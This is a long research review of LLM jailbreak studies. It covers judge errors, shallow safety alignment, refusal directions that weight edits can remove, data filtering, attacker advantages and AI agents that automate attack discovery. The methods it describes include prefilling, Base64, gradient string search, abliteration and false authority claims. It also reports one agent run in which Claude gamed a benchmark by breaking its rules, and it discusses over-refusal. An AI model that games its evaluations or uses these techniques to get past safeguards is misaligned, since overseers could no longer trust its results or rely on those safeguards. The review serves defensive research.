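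The two results are compatible, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only answers that one judge had already rated as successful jailbreaks. That leaves out the obvious refusals, which any judge can recognise. Mu's first set includes refusals, and although the second doesn't, 257 of its 330 answers are failed jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would agree with people 78% of the time. The team that created JADES also created the first set, which may have helped JADES score well on it. The judges are probably fairly good on typical answers and poor on borderline ones. But a long attack on a strong defence produces thousands of answers, and the few that get flagged are mostly borderline.

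The errors described so far make defences look weaker than they are, but judges can also miss successful attacks, which makes defences look stronger. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack strong enough to get past the defence may also fool the judge and be recorded as a failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how often this happens, because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed as safe. Biroli had people check some of the answers that judges had passed in his own tests. Of those that two judges had both passed, 3% were harmful. Because the two judges had passed the great majority of answers, they could have missed more successful attacks than they caught.

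The choice of judge can change a result by more than a defence does. On the same outputs from one model, Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. People agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Switching from the first judge to the second would cut the measured success rate per try by more than 90% without changing the model.

Several remedies are fairly easy. Designers can have people label a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from their own experiment, then correct the success rate for both kinds of error. The sample should come from their own experiment because a judge's accuracy on other data may not carry over. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is genuine. Mu found that judges with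 a structured procedure, such as JADES, did better than those that give a single overall verdict.

### Are successful jailbreaks always useful?

Defences don't always look strong when they are first published, and early papers on attacks often exaggerated how well the attacks worked. One reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Early judges often counted any answer that wasn't an outright refusal as a success.

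Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores how useful an answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore scores close to zero even if the model was willing to help. On 1,361 answers that people had rated on the same scale, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both off by no more than about 0.02 on average.

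Souly and colleagues then used StrongREJECT to test 37 jailbreaks on three models that are now obsolete, and most scored low. But an attacker can try many jailbreaks, and when the researchers took the best of the 37 results for each request, the scores rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. Many published attacks were therefore weaker than reported, but the models were still very easy to jailbreak.

The answers are poor partly because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this by running the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered without them. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

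*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) turns this loss into a measure. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so the study made models refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The tax is

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" means without the artificial refusals, and "after" counts only the answers for which the jailbreak worked. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is one third. An attack success rate leaves this loss out and so exaggerates what the attacker gains.

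Stronger models lose less of their capability when jailbroken, so counts of successful jailbreaks exaggerate the danger much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions. The more capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks. Some loss remained on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and early tests of the models as agents suggested a substantial loss there. All of the models came from one company, so the trend may differ elsewhere, but developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will be too impaired to help.

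A defence can also look stronger than it is if the judge counts useless answers as successful attacks. Suppose an undefended model responds to 100 harmful requests with real help for 10 and harmful-sounding nonsense for 60, and a lenient judge counts all 70 as successes. A defence that turned only the nonsense into refusals would appear to cut the attack success rate from 70% to 10%, with no gain in safety. A judge that counted only useful answers would put the rate at 10% both with and without the defence.

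### What does a low success rate cost ordinary users?

A designer can also get a low attack success rate by blocking too much and not reporting it. Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier as an output filter for Llama 2 while the model answered SQuAD, a set of harmless reading-comprehension questions. The filter rejected 64.3% of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Nobody designed the classifier to filter such answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works as a judge. But a defence that used it this way would get a perfect score from HarmBench's own judge while refusing most reading-comprehension questions. The toxicity filter from DecodingTrust didn't lower the SQuAD score at all, a difference that the attack results alone wouldn't have shown.

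A defence can look both strong and useful if its designers report attack results at a strict threshold and usefulness results at a lenient one. They can avoid this by testing harmless requests with exactly the same settings as the attacks. For prompt injection, a study by He and colleagues goes further and measures whether the assistant still finishes the user's task while under attack, because an assistant that stops working has also failed its user. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which entrants' defences also had to answer harmless requests. The median team gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of them at the first attempt, so it is feasible to test security and usefulness together. These requests were ordinary, though, and harmless questions about pathogens or hacking would be a harder test.

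### Do publication incentives explain the pattern?

A defence with a 2% attack success rate is easier to publish than one with a 60% rate, and a designer who keeps looking for attacks can only make the result worse. These incentives probably affect published results, but there is little direct evidence of how much, and much of that evidence is equally consistent with honest mistakes.

The best indirect evidence that researchers' interests bias their results is that errors tend to favour whoever wrote the paper. Designers of defences have reported attack success rates that were too low, and Souly and colleagues think that exaggeration by developers of attacks is "perhaps more common than not". If researchers were merely careless, one might expect about as many errors in the other direction. But the weak tests were also easier to run. Designers who reuse published attacks and attack developers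 who count every non-refusal as a success may only be trying to save work.

Souly and colleagues blame the lack of a good standard benchmark. That can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have had several such benchmarks since 2024 and designers still report figures that later tests overturn. Rando and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the problem. Defences for image classifiers kept failing even when their designers tested them adaptively, which gives this view some support.

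Selective publication can also bias the record, even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 20 teams each build a defence with a true attack success rate of 30% and test it on 50 requests. The luckiest team will measure about 18%, and that team is the most likely to publish. This bias is far too small to turn a true rate of 90% into a reported rate near zero. Unadapted attacks and small attack budgets can produce errors of that size, as the Purple Problem and the repeated-sampling experiments show.

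A better test of incentives would have an independent team attack the same defence with the same budget and judge, then compare its results with the designers'. If the outsiders did much better, the likely reason would be motivation or fresh ideas. Paying some of the designers for each successful attack on their own defence could help distinguish the two. Journals and conferences could also ask designers to state in advance which attacks they will run and for how long, which would at least keep them from stopping when the results look good.

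## What in the models themselves leaves room for new attacks?

Poor testing can hide a defence's weaknesses, but most explanations of what causes them start with the order of a language model's training. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. They then train it, on far less data, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. As a result, the model can do many things that its safety training never covered.

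### Two ways safety training can fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One is *competing objectives*: developers train a model to be helpful and to write plausible text as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, a request can include a harmless-looking instruction about how to begin the answer. The model has to disobey that instruction to refuse, and once it has obeyed, a refusal is unlikely to follow from the text it has already written.

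"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. One is *mismatched generalisation*, meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training didn't cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained few examples of refusing requests written in it.

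The two explanations lead to different predictions about new attacks. If objectives compete, attackers should keep finding prompts that set refusal against the model's other objectives, however large the model, because the conflict comes from what developers train it to do. If generalisation is mismatched, each new ability should bring new attacks, and an attack in an unusual format should fail on a model too weak to read that format.

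Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in early 2023 but are long obsolete. They sent 32 harmful requests, based on the developers' own red teaming, through an ordinary chat interface. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic phrase worked on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, but the difference was only five requests. Rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal gave a clearer result. They worked on 25% of requests, and reversing them reduced this to zero.

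The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude v1.3. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded on 3%, mostly because that model couldn't decode the text. This difference is what mismatched generalisation predicts, and it means a more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways.

Combinations of attacks worked best, and one succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4. On each model, at least one attack worked for each of the 32 requests. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against role-play attacks. These almost never worked on it, and it even refused a harmless request put in that form. Other attacks still worked, so training against one family of attacks had not protected it against others.

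*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) is a more recent test of mismatched generalisation. It starts from the idea that techniques a model resists one at a time may work together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, many random combinations of known techniques jailbroke Grok 4.5, which fits this idea. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fit it.

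The MLCommons benchmark suggests that developers have closed some gaps and not others. Wei and colleagues had listed asking for the answer in a structured format as another case of mismatched generalisation in 2023. In the benchmark, this attack still worked much better than encoding the request, although some models may simply have been unable to decode the encoded requests.

Both explanations fit too many attacks. Xu and colleagues' catalogue of 34 attacks has a category of eight that rely on persuasion or framing and exploit models' tendency to be helpful, which sounds like competing objectives. Another category, of three, exploits gaps such as poor handling of some languages, which sounds like mismatched generalisation. But the first category includes an attack that disguises requests as computer code, which would fit the second just as well. If either explanation can account for an attack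 after it has worked, they don't help much in predicting which attack will work next.

### Are refusals only a few words deep?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a more specific claim. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, and called this *shallow safety alignment*. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

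P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that its first token begins one, multiplied by the probability that it continues from there. Training can make this product tiny by making the first probability tiny, even if the second stays near 100%. The model then looks safe until something gets it past the first token.

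Qi and colleagues first showed that this shortcut exists. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The version of the model from before safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its answers to begin with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, a refusal is usually followed by more refusal, so even a model without safety training continues the pattern.

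To find out whether real safety training takes the shortcut, they fed harmful answers to models from before and after the training and compared the two models' predictions at each token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the earlier model, respectively, give to the next token v. D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, D was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

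This result is unsurprising given how developers train models. People who write example answers don't normally start explaining how to build a bomb and then stop to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those answers reliably begin with a refusal, training hardly ever includes answers that start badly.

If only the opening of an answer is protected, that explains several attacks. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Greedy Coordinate Gradient gets past the protected opening by searching for a string that makes an agreeable one likely. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, also does most of its damage at the start of the answer. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5%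 to 87.9%.

To fix this, they trained the model to recover. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer runs for up to 100 tokens and then switches to a refusal, and mixed in ordinary questions and answers to keep the model useful. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
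| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, main request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the attack's original set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, main request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, the attack's original set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The fix barely reduced the quality of ordinary answers. Afterwards, attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, which closely resemble the new training examples, worked less than 5% of the time, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also still broke the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues largely prevented this with a training rule that limits changes to the first five tokens of an answer. It cut the success rate of one such attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. The rule helps a company that sells fine-tuning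 as a service and controls the training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without it.

DERTA also trains a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, but human red teamers still broke the defence on most requests, usually over several turns. This training probably doesn't help much when the conversation has made the whole answer look acceptable.

Later work suggests that safety training can reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Its staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as a standard method, and 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100. The model also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm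 grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is hard to read from the words of the answer, but it is clear when a developer inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So the model has information it could use to stop, but ordinary safety training doesn't make it do so.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the mechanism behind refusals inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. One can think of the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average points:

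r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

They did this for each layer and for several token positions just before the answer begins. They then kept the version of r that most affected refusals on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour least.

Researchers tested the direction r in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along r from every internal state stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

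An attacker can make the same change permanent by editing the weights, which costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. This requires access to the weights but no examples of harmful answers. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Safety training had evidently left the models' abilities in place and added a refusal mechanism that anyone with the weights could disable.

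Arditi and colleagues also traced how a jailbreak affected this switch in a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. When they added an adversarial string to harmful requests, the signal along r fell to roughly the level seen with harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that normally contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial string. This analysis covered only one string on one model, so it illustrates how a jailbreak can work but may not describe jailbreaks in general.

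"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" now looks like too simple a claim. The paper's own results already contained a hint of this. With the refusal direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its usual safety-focused system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to search for refusal directions. In every model tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning up to five perpendicular directions whose positive mixtures also control refusal. They then found several directions that were independent in a stricter sense, in that removing one left the strength of the others unchanged throughout the model. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusals more effectively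 than removing the direction found by averaging. Strings optimised to suppress one of these directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so an attacker can also reach at least one of them through the prompt.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 groups of requests that a model might decline, including dangerous ones, incomplete ones and ones beyond its abilities. The refusal directions for different groups typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them to the model's internal states had almost the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. With the safety direction removed, the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. The direction Arditi and colleagues found is therefore a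 powerful control on refusal, but there are others.

### Registering harm without refusing

A model's internal signal that a request is harmful is separate from its signal to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed this in 2025 and found that a jailbreak can suppress the model's refusal while the harm signal remains.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. With a role-play attack, the harm signal stayed high and the refusal signal dropped. This may reflect competing objectives, since the model registered the harm and complied anyway. With a request disguised as code, both signals were low, which may reflect mismatched generalisation, since the model didn't register the harm. These links are tentative because there was only one attack of each type.

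The remaining attack, PAIR, fits less well. It lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal high, and the jailbreaks still succeeded. If a strong refusal signal before the answer were enough to cause a refusal, they should have failed.

Once the model started answering, the harm signal returned, strongly for role-play and PAIR and more weakly for code. Chua and colleagues therefore retrained two models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both in the request and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Average attack success across four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 in each model, and over-refusal did not increase. These were standard black-box attacks, so the results don't show how the method would do against an attacker who targets it, as Derya and Sunar targeted a detector that reads internal states.

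### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

In all these explanations, the model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and safety training only affects whether it comes out. Jain and co-workers (not the team behind *Adaptive Adversaries*) argued in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more fine-tuning can then remove the wrapper. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this explanation and reports that attackers could consistently undo existing protections against tampering within several hundred training steps.

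O'Brien and colleagues tried leaving the knowledge out from the start. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In the stricter version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In the other, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

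The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on biothreat questions asked without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by circuit breakers. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly removed the circuit breakers' protection, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

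A jailbreak can make a filtered model cooperate, but it can't extract an answer the model never learned. However, filtering covers only what is stored in the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, so an attacker can get round the filter by supplying the material or by using a model that can search the web. Circuit breakers helped here because they made it harder for the model to use the supplied text. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

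How serious this limit is depends on the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could have found it too, so the model adds little. I worry more about material that is public but too technical for the attacker to use unaided, because a capable model is good at explaining it.

The experiment used small models that weren't chatbots, and its questions tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the other biology in its training data. Filtering is also less suited to harms that don't depend on specialist documents, such as writing threatening letters.

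### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Larger size alone has not reliably protected models from jailbreaks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which models with more pretraining did worse on jailbreak tests, and another in which larger models were modestly but inconsistently more robust. In 2026 tests, known jailbreaks had much less effect on the larger models in the MLCommons benchmark than on the smaller ones, but an adaptive attack program still got past DeepSeek-V4-Flash on nearly every request. These models also differ in their safety training, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

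Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI ran a cleaner test of reasoning time. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two 2024 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and varied the amount of reasoning without training either model against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems where the attacker tries to force a wrong result, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

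The researchers also had 40 human red teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red teamers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
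| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding an attack, but 23 attempts would still take an afternoon at most. An automated attacker that could freely rewrite harmful requests and learn from its failures succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues blame this last result on unclear rules. The attacker usually began by rewriting the question to remove any sign of bad intent, and OpenAI's policies may well allow an answer to the new version. That is a reasonable explanation of the model's behaviour, but the answer is just as useful to the attacker if the policy allows it. As their argument makes clear, reasoning helps a model apply a rule it has already learned to an unfamiliar case, which should narrow the mismatch in generalisation, but it can't make up for a rule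 that is missing or vague.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted the prompt much better. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust when attackers can access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the training data, so models that are already robust gain more than weak ones. Longer reasoning may therefore widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended models.

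### Which explanations have causal evidence?

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one thing and watched the result. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without certain documents, so they could attribute the missing knowledge to the filter. Zaremba and colleagues varied reasoning time within the same model. Arditi and colleagues turned refusals off and on by changing internal states, which establishes that the refusal direction affects refusals in those 13 models, but not that ordinary jailbreaks work by suppressing it. The evidence that they do is mostly correlational, and PAIR seems to be an exception.

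The evidence for shallow safety alignment is partly descriptive and partly experimental. Comparing predictions token by token describes what training did. Supplying the opening of an answer is an experiment, and it shows that the opening strongly affects what follows. The retraining result also supports the explanation, but the retrained model had seen extra safety examples as well as ones that reach deeper into the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional training.

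Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation have the weakest causal support, although they are the broadest explanations and the most useful for predicting future attacks. Wei and colleagues varied the wording of prompts and showed that particular instructions mattered. But both explanations are about training, which the researchers couldn't vary or inspect in commercial models. They describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation". A direct test would be to give identical models narrower or broader safety training, then check whether attacks in unfamiliar formats succeed less often on those with the broader training.

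## Why does the attacker have the advantage?

Attackers have beaten defences as different as a few lines of instructions and a fully retrained model, which suggests that they have general advantages. There are at least four: the defender has to commit first, the attacker needs only one success, attackers can copy one another, and every harmless request a defence blocks makes the model less useful.

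### The defender goes first

A developer has to release a defence before outsiders can attack it, so attackers can study it and choose a method to suit it. Suppose a developer can run only one of two filters. One catches requests hidden in computer code, and the other catches requests hidden in role-play. An attacker who knows which filter is running uses the disguise it doesn't catch and always succeeds. If the attacker had to choose first, the developer would run the matching filter and always block the request.

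The general rule is

min over D of [max over A of s(A, D)] ≥ max over A of [min over D of s(A, D)]

where s(A, D) is the success rate of attack A against defence D. The left side is the success rate when the defender chooses first, and the right side is the rate when the attacker does, assuming that both choose as well as they can. Going first therefore never helps the defender. It would do no harm if some defence stopped every attack, because the left side would then be zero. The order matters in practice because the known defences stop some attacks and not others.

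Keeping the filter secret helps only briefly. If the developer picks one of the two filters at random, the attacker's first try has a 50% chance of working. If that fails, a second try with the other disguise is certain to work. The developer gains more by changing the filter after seeing the attack, which amounts to an extra turn.

### One way in is enough

Xu and colleagues catalogued 34 attacks. If a defence stopped each of them on 95% of requests, and its failures were independent, at least one of the 34 would succeed on 83% of requests (1 − 0.95³⁴). Real failures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but each new attack can only improve the attacker's chances.

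Attackers can also choose which model to attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead, so the best-defended models don't determine how safe the public is.

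However, the easiest model to jailbreak may not be the most useful to an attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, published British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

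### Attackers copy one another

A jailbreak is usually just text, so anyone who sees a working one can reuse it. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 per person.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured this kind of copying in Tensor Trust, an online prompt-injection game. Players guarded a pretend bank account with written instructions to a language model, and broke into other accounts by submitting text. They could read every attack on their own account. Of the attacks that broke their own defence, players reused 10.0% against somebody else within a week. They used only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. They rarely reused attacks that had failed, even ones that nearly worked.

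Jailbreaks may spread at a different rate today or outside the game, because the records cover 2023 and 2024, the models are obsolete, and the game rewarded attacking. Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others. Still, in 23.2% of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, the attacker used a text they had received earlier.

An attack's exact wording often fails on a different model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, only 12% of the trials worked. Techniques seem to carry over better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that several strategies people discovered, such as spreading a request over many turns, transfer well between models.

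Defenders can learn from a shared attack too. In Tensor Trust, players who returned within a week of a breach changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of attacks from the same family then fell by 24.5 percentage points against those players, relative to other defenders.

### The price of false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if it also catches all 10 harmful requests, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In general,

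share of alarms that are real = h·π / (h·π + f·(1 − π))

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, h is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Here π is one in a million, so f would also have to fall to about one in a million before half the alarms were real.

If each alarm took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to check them all. It could automatically block every flagged request instead, but that would turn away 10,000 legitimate users a day. An attacker whose request is blocked loses very little and can reword it. To catch the reworded version, the developer may have to make the filter stricter, which raises f again.

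The figure of 10 harmful requests is invented, and the real number could be much higher. But even with 1,000 harmful requests a day, false alarms would outnumber real ones ten to one. A second, more careful check helps, as when Anthropic pairs a probe with a classifier. If the second check wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, only 100 would remain, though it might also dismiss some real alarms.

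Requests with both harmless and harmful uses are a harder problem. Someone who asks a model to find security flaws in a program may maintain that program or may be planning to break into it, and the wording may be the same in either case. Suppose 1,000 people send this same request each day and one of them is an attacker. A filter that uses only the text has to either refuse 999 legitimate users or help the attacker. Better classifiers can reduce ordinary mistakes, but to tell identical messages apart, the developer needs other information, such as who the user is.

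Attackers can disguise a harmful request as one of these ambiguous ones. The automated attacker in Zaremba and colleagues' tests did this by removing any sign of bad intent from its questions.

### AI systems that find attacks

Finding a new attack used to take a skilled person, but AI models can now do much of the work. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods and their scores. The agents wrote a new method, tested it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and tried again. They were improving the programs that search for adversarial strings, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves.

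One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether messages break a safety policy. Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack methods in two separate runs of 100 attempts, practising on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested its methods and published ones on 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction. The best published method got 47.5% of them past the safeguard, while the best methods from Claude's two runs got 75% and 80% past. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because the researchers picked the best method from each run by its score on those same 40 requests. An attacker would still have to get the model behind the safeguard to answer.

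Other methods from the project transferred to a defence that the agents had never seen. The agents developed these methods on three older open models, by trying to make the models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the methods for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The best methods from Claude and from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, while the best published method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

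Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published methods, and the agents produced few new ideas. Claude did much worse when it started with only one of those methods instead of the whole library. In one run, it stopped finding real improvements and began to game the test, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. *Claudini* also cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 21% of image-classifier defences published by researchers, although newer models may have narrowed the gap.

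Language models can also write the jailbreaks themselves, as Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver reported in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). In Jain and colleagues' contests, the leading models that played the attackers improved by learning from their failed attempts.

To test how much the attacker's ability matters, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their safety training, so that they would agree to act as attackers. They ran these models against 29 targets using four automated methods, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. More capable models made better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. Changing the judge hardly affected whether any of the 25 tries succeeded, so an expensive judge was unnecessary.

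They measured capability by the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

and the typical relationship across targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73·δ − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that scores 80% succeeds on about 31% of requests to a target that also scores 80%, and on about 10% of requests to a target that scores 90%. An attacker that scores 90% succeeds on about 65% of requests to a target that scores 80%. A deployed model can therefore become easier to jailbreak as better attackers appear, even if the model itself doesn't change. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing existing systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

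The formula also predicts that human attackers will do worse as models improve. That prediction is based on human ability staying fixed, but people learn from one another and can use AI tools. Exam scores are also a poor measure of safety training. Four early Llama models, all now obsolete, were much harder to jailbreak than the formula predicts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was over-cautious and that Llama 3 8B was probably trained on attacks. Work on safety can therefore outweigh a gap in capability, though it sometimes increases over-refusal.

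### Old attacks that still work

Some recent models' defences failed against existing attacks. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and all of them worked. More than a year later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every harmful request made without a jailbreak, but three simple attacks almost always worked.

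| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
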